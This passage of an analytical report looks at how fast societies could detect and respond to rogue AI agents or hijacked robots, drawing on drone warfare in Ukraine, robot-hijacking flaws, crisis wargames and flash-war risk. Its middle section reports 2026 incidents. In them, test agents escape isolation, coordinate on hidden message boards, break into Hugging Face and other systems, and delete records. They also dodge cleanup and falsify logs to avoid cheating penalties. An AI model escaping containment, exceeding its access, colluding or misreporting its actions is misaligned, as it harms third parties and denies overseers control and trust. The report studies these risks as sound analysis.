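| Early September 2026 | No figure | About 60% stopped |
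| Early October 2026 | No figure | 77% stopped, by ISW's estimate |
| 22–28 November 2026 | 1,126 | 77% stopped |

Ukraine therefore needed about three months after the first mass use of jets before it could stop three-quarters of them, and it had a head start. An engineer told the Kyiv Independent that his team had warning because the jets were introduced slowly, and that it already had prototypes fast enough to engage them.

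Defenders also had to keep their older defences in place. Moskalenko (2026), in *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*, argues that because Russia still uses its old kinds of drone, each new kind adds another layer to a defence system that already needs people and equipment. He also notes that interceptor operators have to see their target through a camera, so bad weather makes them less effective.

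In October 2026 Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite internet service, stopped working on terminals moving at 100 mph or more. Many of the faster interceptors rely on it. Elon Musk said he had ordered the restriction, as Cybernews reported in *Here's how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine's defenses* (2026). The interception rate fell by only about three percentage points, which suggests that other layers of defense compensated. A government that shut down networks to isolate a rogue AI might also disable some of its own interceptors, and it might have fewer other layers to compensate.

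### Operation Spiderweb

Long-range attacks normally give some warning. A conventional Shahed takes about two hours and forty minutes to fly 500 kilometres, and a jet at 500 km/h takes an hour. But a small drone flying at 60 km/h from five kilometres away arrives in five minutes.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service used that advantage in Operation Spiderweb. It had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and hidden them in lorries, which released them near several air bases. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The preparations took about eighteen months, and Russian security services gave no public sign of noticing them. Many people near the bases had no warning until they saw drones rising from parked lorries.

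Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which around ten were destroyed. Russia said it had repelled the attacks in three of the five regions targeted. No reliable public timeline shows how many minutes each base took to react, but Russian police began searching lorries only after the drones had struck. Better-placed guards might have stopped some of the drones, but troops arriving an hour later would have been too late to stop any.

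The drones targeted aircraft, so the operation is weak evidence of how many people such an attack could kill. It also took a lot of human work. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that every drone had an operator. To do the same, an AI would need smugglers and drivers, or robots that nobody thought to inspect. But the operation shows that a hidden force can prepare for more than a year inside a country at war, even when its security services are already looking for saboteurs.

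### How autonomous the weapons are

Jamming can cut a drone's radio link to its pilot, so both sides have a reason to make drones more autonomous. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* says engineers can respond to jamming by letting software recognise targets or navigate, or by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds in flight. It adds that militaries are still evaluating how well highly autonomous systems work in real operations.

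Some autonomous weapons have existed for decades. Maas and colleagues note that dozens of countries protect warships with guns that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles without further human action. This is much easier than recognising people in a street, because the guns defend a small area where almost anything approaching at high speed is a threat.

Most drones in Ukraine do not meet the definition, because a person still selects what they attack. A basic Shahed flies without a pilot, but people choose its destination before launch. Some first-person-view drones can steer themselves over the last stretch once the pilot has picked a target, which helps when jamming cuts the link.

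Claims about drones that choose their own targets are harder to check. In 2021 a United Nations panel suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones might have hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before, but it did not establish that they had attacked anyone autonomously. Manufacturers also advertise AI guidance they have yet to deliver. F-Drones, for example, plans to add AI to an interceptor still in development, according to Antena 3. A video of a drone hitting a soldier usually does not show whether a pilot or a program chose him, so outsiders may not notice when autonomous targeting becomes common.

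As of late 2026, no public evidence confirms that anyone has used a large swarm that searches for and kills people without human approval. If defenders still needed a trained operator for every interceptor, as most Ukrainian crews do, the owner of such a swarm could add machines much faster than the defenders could add operators.

### Cities without a war

Ukraine has high interception rates, but it has also been at war for years. As a result, only two of the five stages of the response delay, detection and suppression, still take much time in an ordinary raid.

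Defenders with less experience of cheap drones can suffer heavy damage, as the fighting in the Persian Gulf in 2026 showed. According to the Kyiv Independent, Iranian drones got through sophisticated American air defences and did billions of dollars' worth of damage, and Ukrainian specialists and interceptors were then brought in to help protect American bases. It is encouraging that knowledge gained in one war can reach another quickly, but the help came after the first damage, and the bases were military targets in a region that had long expected attacks.

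A city far from any front would be even less prepared. Kyiv and the surrounding region now have ground-based anti-drone gun turrets, but Antena 3 reports that extending them to the whole country would take a long time and considerable resources. A country at peace would have to fund such defences for every large city, perhaps for decades, even though an attack might never come.

Hijacked robots would also lack some of the weaknesses of Russia's drones. Russia has to build its drones before it can launch them, and Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone expert, says the jet-powered ones go almost straight from the factory to the attack. Ukraine therefore tries to hit the factories and launch sites, but such strikes would not stop robots that were already in use when they were hijacked. An interceptor built to ram a drone in open sky would also be little use against a delivery robot in a crowd.

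Modern defences also consist of machines and software, so a rogue AI might try to take them over. Russia can jam Ukrainian interceptors and bomb the factories that make them, but there is no sign that it has turned the interceptors against Ukrainian cities. A city protected by thousands of networked interceptors of one make would depend on the security of their software updates, just as it does with its delivery robots.

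### Do defenders catch up?

Ukraine's record against conventional Shaheds is the best evidence that defenders adapt quickly. Ukraine raised its interception rate while attacks were growing, using interceptors that cost far less than their targets, and forced Russia to switch to more expensive and complex jet-powered drones. Total Russian launches fell below 6,000 in June and below 5,000 in July. Ukraine then improved against the jet-powered drones within a few months, despite interruptions to its satellite service.

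The fall in launches did not last. In the last full week of November, Russia launched more than 1,900 drones. At that pace, it would launch more than 8,000 in a month, exceeding May's total. More drones were also getting past the defences. If the defences had stopped drones at their peak rate of 95% throughout May, about 375 of that month's 7,500 would have got through. In October, 1,614 got through, although Russia launched fewer drones than in May. ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* assesses that months of strikes on Ukrainian supply routes, including drone strikes, probably helped Russian troops to advance at the front.

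The attackers' advantage seems to come mainly from choosing when to change weapons. Russia could switch to jet-powered drones when its old ones stopped being effective, and Ukraine had to respond while the new ones were arriving. Russia launched about 4,000 of them in July and August. Even if Ukraine had stopped 60% from the start, 1,600 would have got through before its defences reached their early-September level. But each attack gave the defenders new information, and neither side has kept a decisive lead for long.

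Adaptation cannot help against single-use drones that all arrive at once, but it would matter against robots that kill repeatedly. In the earlier model, 100,000 robots together killed 10,000 people a day, so a defence that took three months to develop would arrive after about 900,000 deaths, just below the threshold for a global catastrophe. Ukraine needed three months even though it already had trained crews, working factories and prototypes.

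## How long it took to notice rogue AI agents and hijacked robots

A city at peace, unlike one in Ukraine, would first have to find out that it was under attack, and by whom. Several organisations had to do this in 2026 after AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps by themselves, broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Nobody died, and the agents controlled no robots, but the dates of these incidents are among the few real measurements of how long it takes to detect an attack by a machine and identify the attacker.

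### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of their safeguards to see what they could do, and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They found ways to communicate with each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seem to have done it mainly to learn how the test would be scored.

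METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of these used an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July and first ran their own commands there at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several clusters of servers.

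Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the detection to an AI system that sorts security alerts, and the blogger Dubach reports that the company cut off the intruders on 13 July. Hugging Face therefore took about two days to detect and contain the intrusion. It later changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that it would have reacted sooner on a weekday.

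The company also used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded actions, and says this took hours instead of days. Safeguards in the first models it tried blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers.

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. The company did not know which model was responsible or who was running it, and reported the attack to the police.

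The answer came from OpenAI four days later, partly by luck. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July. On 19 July an alert warned of suspicious activity inside OpenAI's network. The next day OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had left behind and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the attack, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

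It therefore took nine days from the first intrusion to identify the attackers, and seven from the day Hugging Face cut them off. Hugging Face could defend itself without knowing who they were. OpenAI could have stopped them at the source but did not know it needed to, and between 13 and 19 July agents broke further into OpenAI's own research network. METR reports that the attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but does not know why so many ended at once.

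Those days without an answer could have been dangerous. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, says the attack would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Until 20 July, neither company had evidence to rule out a Chinese origin.

### Warnings that came earlier

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble nearly eight weeks before its alert of 19 July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders correctly traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

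On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server they were using to communicate. Responders investigated the next day, found that intruders had gained administrator-level control, and took the server offline within hours. They had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server started. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders of the July response did not know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant.

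By 27 June responders had found the right test and the right message board, but they did not judge the events dangerous enough to interrupt the work. Press accounts treat this as a failure to notice. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) says staff missed the message board for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is closer to the technical report, saying that the company both missed signs and failed to act on them.

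Even after OpenAI took the problem seriously, responders needed five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, from the alert at 12:03 on 19 July until 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and created a new administrator account, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next morning. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload using that family of models, but they found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

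In the fictional city, soldiers took up positions four hours and fifty-five minutes after the first robot hit a pedestrian. OpenAI took longer than that to begin stopping its own software on its own computers, even though this required no weapons or travel. The fictional delays were therefore not especially pessimistic.

The comparison may be partly unfair to OpenAI, which says that it ran these tests without the safeguards used on its public products, and that those safeguards would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Better monitoring might have detected the behaviour much sooner. But a rogue AI could do most of its preparation wherever monitoring was weakest, which in this case was inside the laboratory.

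### Other incidents

Hugging Face was one of many cases. The table gives separate dates for when someone noticed unusual activity, when someone identified its source, and when the public or the affected organisation learned of it.

| Incident | When it happened | Detection | Attribution | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter real organisations' systems during tests | From April | No public date | No public date | 30 July; a fourth case in September |
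| OpenAI agents use a German wiki as a message board | From May | By 19 June, by the site's administrator | By late August, by outside researchers | 4 September |
| Test of Google's Gemini | May | No public date | No public date | Confirmed about 19 September |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | No public date | No public date | Government told on 10 September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July at Hugging Face; 19 July at OpenAI | 20 July | Attack on 16 July, source on 21 July |
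| OpenAI training run | 20 September | Within minutes | At once, since it was OpenAI's own run | By 25 September |
| Agents probe Epoch AI's website | 20 October | By Epoch AI; no exact date | Named by the firm running the test | 16 November |
| OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy emails secretly | A few weeks before disclosure | No public date | OpenAI's own agent | 18 November |

Rogue agents can take months to detect and trace when the damage is small, as happened with the German wiki. The agents made more than 15,000 edits to the site, which is for programmers. Its administrator was already deleting pages by 19 June, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, and one agent responded by naming a backup page so that it would come last in the alphabetical clean-up. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the pages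 more than two months later while searching the internet for agents acting without permission. They connected the edits to OpenAI partly through visitors' network addresses.

OpenAI was slow to disclose that incident as well. The Next Web reports that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks when Reuters published the story, and had kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had already stopped the agents, this silence did not delay the response further. But it kept other website owners from checking whether the same thing had happened to them, and kept outsiders from connecting the incidents.

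The delay in the Australian case is harder to explain. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes a lawsuit, filed in November, in which California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The government heard about the Medicare incident twelve weeks after it happened. Almost all of that delay was late disclosure if OpenAI found out in June, or late detection if it found out in September. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's breaches, the first of which happened at least three months before the announcement.

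Anthropic's agents could reach the internet without breaking out of their tests. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* explains that configuration errors had left some tests connected, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. One reached a real business with a name like its fictional target's, then downloaded user data and deleted records. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* lists this as one of four such cases. Staff who believe a test is sealed have little reason to watch for victims outside it.

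Detection had improved greatly by 20 September, if California's complaint is accurate. An agent in a training run escaped its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. That is still far shorter than eight days, and most of the delay now came from deciding to stop the run rather than from detecting the problem. No court has tested the claims in the complaint, which OpenAI rejects as filed.

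In October about 40 AI agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, looking for the answers to problems that did not exist. Epoch noticed and opened a "hotline" through which the agents could write to its staff. Within three hours it received 487 messages and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had set up. Trajectory Labs, the company running the experiment, said that the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch could not verify this independently, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of the case. As at Hugging Face, reliable attribution depended on the people running the agents.

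### Too many alarms

Someone also has to find the dangerous incident among the harmless ones. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. At an hour per incident, one person would need about ten years of full-time work to review 20,000 of them. AI can do much of the sorting, but METR used AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts and describes the agents as often unreliable.

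Published counts vary widely because they measure different things. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August. According to the complaint, OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count is the company's own, and many of the cases may have harmed nobody. By the time it told the investigators, OpenAI had made 27 cases public, so if the complaint is right, people relying on public information in November knew of about a third of the total.

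People can also mistake ordinary failures for an attack. In November network failures hit Microsoft, the airline regulator FAA, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, said on television that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible, but added that he was 98% certain the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to a router installation at the FAA, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. Shutting down networks because of that suspicion would have caused far more disruption than the faults did.

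### Robots already in use

Documented cases of robot hijacking have caused much less damage. Most involve flaws that researchers found and reported before anyone used them to hurt people.

In February 2026 The Verge reported that Sammy Azdoufal had gained access to about 7,000 DJI vacuum cleaners in 24 countries when he only wanted to steer his own new one with a games controller. He could drive them and see through their cameras. DJI said it had identified the flaw in late January, and it fixed the problem with two updates, the second on 10 February.

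A more worrying flaw affected humanoid robots and robot dogs made by the Chinese company Unitree. The security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that one infected robot could infect others nearby without human help. They contacted Unitree in May 2025 and published their findings in September, after the company had stopped replying. Unitree then said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers soon.

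| Machines | Number exposed | Time from first report to a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Subaru cars with an online account, flaw published January 2025 | Millions | One day |
| Unitree Go1 robot dogs, March 2025 | About 1,900 | Days after the flaw became public |
| Pudu restaurant and delivery robots, August 2025 | No count; the maker had sold about 100,000 robots | About two and a half weeks |
| Unitree humanoids and newer robot dogs, September 2025 | No count | More than four months |
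| DJI vacuum cleaners, February 2026 | About 7,000 | About two weeks |

The number of exposed machines is a poor guide to the danger. The Subaru flaw let an intruder find, unlock and start a car, but not drive it. The 7,000 vacuum cleaners averaged fewer than 300 per country and could hardly have hurt anyone. Pudu's machines are more like the delivery robots in the invented city, and the company's response was the least reassuring. The researcher who found the flaw got no useful reply until she wrote to large restaurant companies that used the robots. Pudu then fixed it within about two days.

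Makers would probably work faster if people were dying, and Subaru showed that a day can be enough. But all of these companies still controlled their own update systems, and no intruder was trying to lock them out.

In an earlier case, in May 2024, malicious strangers took over Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in several American cities, drove them around people's homes and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. One owner in Minnesota realised within minutes that somebody else was controlling his machine. Each victim had noticed an incident, but the public learned only in October, from Australia's ABC News, that similar attacks had happened in other cities within days of each other. Until then, nobody had told the public that the incidents might be part of one attack.

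### How much carries over to a physical attack

People would notice machines killing pedestrians much sooner than OpenAI noticed its agents, because they would see the deaths without having to review security alerts, and emergency services work at weekends. The eight days between the first intrusion at Hugging Face and OpenAI's alert are therefore a bad estimate of how long detection would take. The Ecovacs case suggests that a more likely difficulty would be connecting reports from different cities to the same make of robot.

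Working out who was responsible might take just as long. The police would have the damaged robots, but the evidence about who sent the malicious instructions would be spread between the robots' maker, the mobile network and perhaps an AI developer abroad that had not yet noticed anything wrong. Hugging Face and OpenAI cooperated willingly, and the agents had left credentials and server names behind, but a hostile state would give investigators no such help.

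The records might also be false. The agents at OpenAI looked for ways to alter the logs of their own actions to avoid losing marks for cheating. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An agent trying to mislead the police would have a stronger reason to falsify its records well.

These incidents probably also understate the delays because they include only cases that somebody eventually noticed. Companies are learning, though. OpenAI is writing rules for when staff must stop a run and who may order it, which should shorten delays like the two hours lost in September. But the agents are improving too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned in September that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. That is one interested party's forecast, but the July agents took less than a day to spread through Hugging Face's systems.

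Even if it took a week to identify the attacker, the killing could be stopped sooner. Hugging Face removed its attackers without knowing who they were, and a robot maker could likewise halt its fleet without knowing who had sent the update. Soldiers might also have to start stopping robots before anyone knew whether the attacker was a criminal, a foreign army or a piece of software.

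## Crisis exercises and simulated escalation

After an attack is detected, political leaders have to decide how to respond, possibly before anyone knows who is responsible. Researchers have studied this decision by giving officials and analysts an invented crisis and recording how they argued about it. The results suggest where the decision could stall. Other researchers have had AI models play national leaders, which bears on the opposite danger, that automated decisions might come too fast for people to stop.

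### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In spring 2025 Smith and colleagues began running an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Four groups played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level meeting that advises the president in a crisis. Each run took two hours, and the players did not have to prepare. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise from the 1990s with a similar format, about an attack on computer networks, and mentions earlier ones about nuclear proliferation.

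RAND's table of participants adds up to 50 people, with 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts. The mix varied widely between runs. Nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts, while all eleven in the fourth had worked in government.

The scenario is set 12 to 18 months after the date of play. In the first turn, a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks abroad. The players question an expert and discuss what the president should do. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, so nobody knows their goals.

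In the first turn of the exercise, about a quarter as many people die as on American roads on an average day. The players were reacting largely to the possibility of further attacks. They said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

### Why the players needed to know who did it

All four groups tried to work out who was responsible, because mobilising against China would rule out the cooperation they wanted with it against terrorists or a rogue AI. If China had launched the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.

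A government can do harm by wrongly offering to cooperate with a rival or by wrongly mobilising against it, but mobilisation is harder to reverse. The government can let an offer of cooperation lapse the next day, whereas mobilising gives the rival a reason to mobilise too, and the rival may continue after the government has realised its mistake. Waiting for better evidence is also dangerous, because a rogue AI would use the time to copy itself.

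To get around this problem, the players looked for what they called no-regret responses, which would be right whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These measures could shorten the response delay because the government could start them while investigators were still looking for the attacker.

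However, few of the listed measures would help on the first day. Strengthening the defences of a national power grid takes far longer than that, and a plan for neutralising robots has no effect until someone carries it out. Isolating data centres is the only measure a president could order at once, and even that could prove a mistake if one of them was running a hospital's records.

### Why they doubted that the government could switch machines off

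In every run, the players wanted to shut down machines that the attacker might have infected, but they thought the government was poorly equipped to do so. They did not know which machines were in use or which were vulnerable. Private companies, some of them abroad, make and operate most of these machines, and the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about what the AI was doing. A compromised robot might also ignore a command to stop, so some players wanted manufacturers to build physical switches into their products. In two runs, other players raised concerns about security and civil rights. Intruders would have a strong incentive to target any switch that lets a government stop a million robots.

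The players had the same difficulty with infrastructure. They wanted a list of the most vulnerable systems so they could unplug those first, but they had only the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which covers whole industries such as energy and food. They also asked what an emergency shutdown would do to the economy and the public, but nobody could tell them.

This is expert opinion, and nobody tried to switch off an actual machine. It is still fairly persuasive, because the group whose members all had government experience reached the same view as the groups made up mostly of analysts. If former senior officials do not know whom to call about a fleet of hijacked delivery robots, there is probably no well-rehearsed procedure for responding.

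### The second turn

Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups wanted to attack them but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also agreed they would need China's help and wished the two governments had already set up a private channel for such emergencies. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks that everyone would need to coordinate a response.

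Two groups debated whether to ask civilians to destroy machines that could hurt people, but neither settled the question. Some participants thought the danger might justify it, while others objected that vigilantes might wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. The lack of an answer matters because in a real attack people would start smashing robots whether or not officials had reached a view.

According to Smith and colleagues, many players thought the rogue AI had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. But the designers had decided how far it spread and had written both turns in advance. A group that isolated every suspect data centre on the first day would still have met the same agents in the same factories a week later, so the exercise cannot show whether a faster response would have contained the attack.

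RAND plans further runs in which players may be able to trace the attack quickly, or in which infrastructure is better protected. Comparing these with the original runs would at least show whether quicker attribution changes players' decisions. A more ambitious design would let the attacker react. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a game about cyber conflict, an AI agent played China and changed its plans after seeing what the American team had chosen to protect. A similar agent could make the second turn of Robot Insurgency depend on the first, but nobody could check how realistic it was, because nobody knows how a real rogue AI would behave.

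### How other exercises dealt with time

| Exercise | Players | Time in the story | What players wanted beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, RAND | 50 in four runs | Two turns, a week apart | Fast attribution, a response plan, a channel to China |
| Viral Uplift, RAND | 119 in ten runs | No public figure | Early warning of new diseases |
| Two Moonshots, RAND | Six runs; no public total | China aims to build AGI within 12 months | A way to check claims about AGI quickly |
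| Canadian workshop, Ottawa | About 30 in one day | Five versions of the year 2030, without turns | Warning, measurable triggers and emergency plans |

*Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise from the same series as Robot Insurgency. The players had to respond to a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI, while several states and armed groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. The difference from Robot Insurgency makes sense because a pandemic spreads for weeks before most of its victims die, so noticing it sooner gives a government time to act. In Los Angeles, the machines are already in plain sight, and the players need to find out who controls them.

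The Two Moonshots exercise suggests that decisions also depend on how much time leaders think they have. The players first heard that China was spending $200 billion to build AGI within a year, and then that an American company claimed to have built it. *Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because they give other officials a chance to object. A government that skipped them after the Los Angeles attack would decide sooner but be more likely to act on a wrong guess about China.

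The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a research organisation, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, hosted the Canadian workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. Security officials, AI researchers and people from the industry discussed several possible futures, the worst of which involved a superintelligence that nobody could control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* that participants expected such an AI to act "much faster than decision makers could make decisions". At the end of the workshop, participants asked for as much warning as possible, measurable milestones, and responses agreed in advance for each milestone.

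The remark about speed is an expectation, and the scenario encouraged it by assuming that it would probably be too late to stop a rogue superintelligence once it could outthink humanity. The request for agreed responses is more useful, because it would allow part of the decision to be made before people are dying. But warning can also make a crisis worse. Some participants expected that if one country were gaining sole control of a superintelligence, its rivals would consider a first strike before the gap grew too wide. Learning of it earlier might make a strike more tempting to them.

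Even without AI, American officials seem unsure how to respond when a cyberattack kills people. CSIS ran three wargames about a large, deadly attack on the United States to find out whether deaths would lead officials to consider military force. In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri note that the United States had mostly treated cyberattacks as natural disasters or crimes, and they conclude that policymakers have no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. Harding (2026) later urged the government, in testimony to Congress, to announce that it regards cyberattacks that endanger life, health or safety as attacks. This would settle before a crisis whether such a cyberattack counts as an attack, but it might also commit a president to retaliate before anyone was sure who was responsible. The announcement also would not deter a rogue AI that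 had no reason to fear retaliation.

### What an exercise cannot time

None of these exercises measured how long a government would take to decide. The Robot Insurgency players had to finish both turns in a two-hour session. In the story, attribution takes a week because the designers needed to move the plot along, and its similarity to the nine days it took to identify the agents that broke into Hugging Face is a coincidence. Real officials would first have to travel to a secure room and listen to agencies that disagreed with one another. Unlike the players, they could also adjourn and ask for more evidence.

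Exercises are better at revealing missing plans and unresolved disagreements. War on the Rocks defends wargames as experiments for problems with little real-world data, which is reasonable when researchers compare people's choices under different conditions. When four groups ask for the same list of vulnerable systems and nobody can produce it, the list probably does not exist. But the four groups were not fully independent, because they faced the same scenario with small changes between runs, and RAND recruited many of the players for their interest in AI.

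To measure how long a response takes, a government would need a drill in which people carry out the actual steps. Staff could telephone every maker of delivery robots at three in the morning and record how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to halt its fleet. No fleet would have to stop, and the measured delay would be much firmer evidence than a tabletop discussion.

### Flash war

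Armed forces could avoid long meetings by letting machines decide, but this risks a "flash war", in which automated forces react to one another faster than people can intervene. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) traces the concern to Paul Scharre, who warned of algorithms outpacing human deliberation. The name comes from the flash crash, a sudden collapse of American share prices on 6 May 2010.

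That afternoon, when traders were already nervous, an investment company set a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and began trading them back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the company's program sold even faster, although few new buyers had appeared. In one period of 14 seconds, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

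At 14:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price of the contracts steadied and soon began to recover. By then the disorder had spread to individual shares, some of which traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, before regaining most of the loss within the hour. The pause had worked without anybody knowing the cause of the fall. American regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation. Prosecutors took nearly five years to charge a London trader with manipulating the market that day, and people still disagree about how much he contributed.

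The stock market also had a market-wide halt in 2010, but it required a 10% fall and did not trigger that year. Regulators later lowered the threshold to 7% and added automatic pauses for individual shares. These circuit breakers give people time to check whether a price is valid.

A flash war could start in much the same way. Suppose a faulty sensor leads one country's automated defence to shoot down a neighbour's patrol drone. The neighbour's system registers a real attack and fires at the launcher. The first system then detects a real attack too and widens its response. If each exchange takes ten seconds and a duty officer needs five minutes to understand what is happening, thirty exchanges will happen before the officer can intervene. Both systems may have followed rules that looked sensible in separate tests.

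In 2010 every order for those contracts passed through one exchange, which could stop all trading in them at once. In a war, a state can pause only its own forces, and it will lose some of them if its enemy keeps firing. It could limit how many shots its machines fire before a person approves more, but the delay would also help a real attacker. Missile strikes also can't be undone, while the stock exchanges cancelled many of the most absurd trades afterwards. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend international limits on the use of AI in key military decisions, and protocols that would make retaliation gradual and predictable. Opponents would have to agree on these before a crisis.

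The comparison exaggerates the speed of physical combat. A share order arrives in a fraction of a second, but a conventional Shahed can take hours to reach its target, leaving time to telephone the other side and perhaps recall the drone. The danger is greater in cyberspace and wherever opposing forces are already within range. War on the Rocks adds that secrecy and uncertain attribution make it hard to deter opponents through clear signals in cyberspace, so an automated defence might not recognise that an opponent has paused.

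A government that automated its response to an attack by machines could cut the decision stage from hours to seconds, which would save lives if the attack were real. But it would also remove the person most likely to notice that the attack was a mistake, or that somebody was trying to provoke a war with a third country.

### Language models in command

If AI systems advise leaders or take over some of their decisions, it matters how readily they escalate. Several recent experiments have tested this with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In one of them, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional superpowers through a nuclear crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

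In every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted what the opponent would do. Each then chose a public statement and a private action without seeing the other's choice. The statement and action did not have to match, so a model could promise restraint while preparing an attack. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident or a misunderstood order, and only that side knew the move was unintended.

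No model ever withdrew or accommodated its opponent, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. The models crossed nuclear thresholds readily, and a few games included a strategic nuclear attack.

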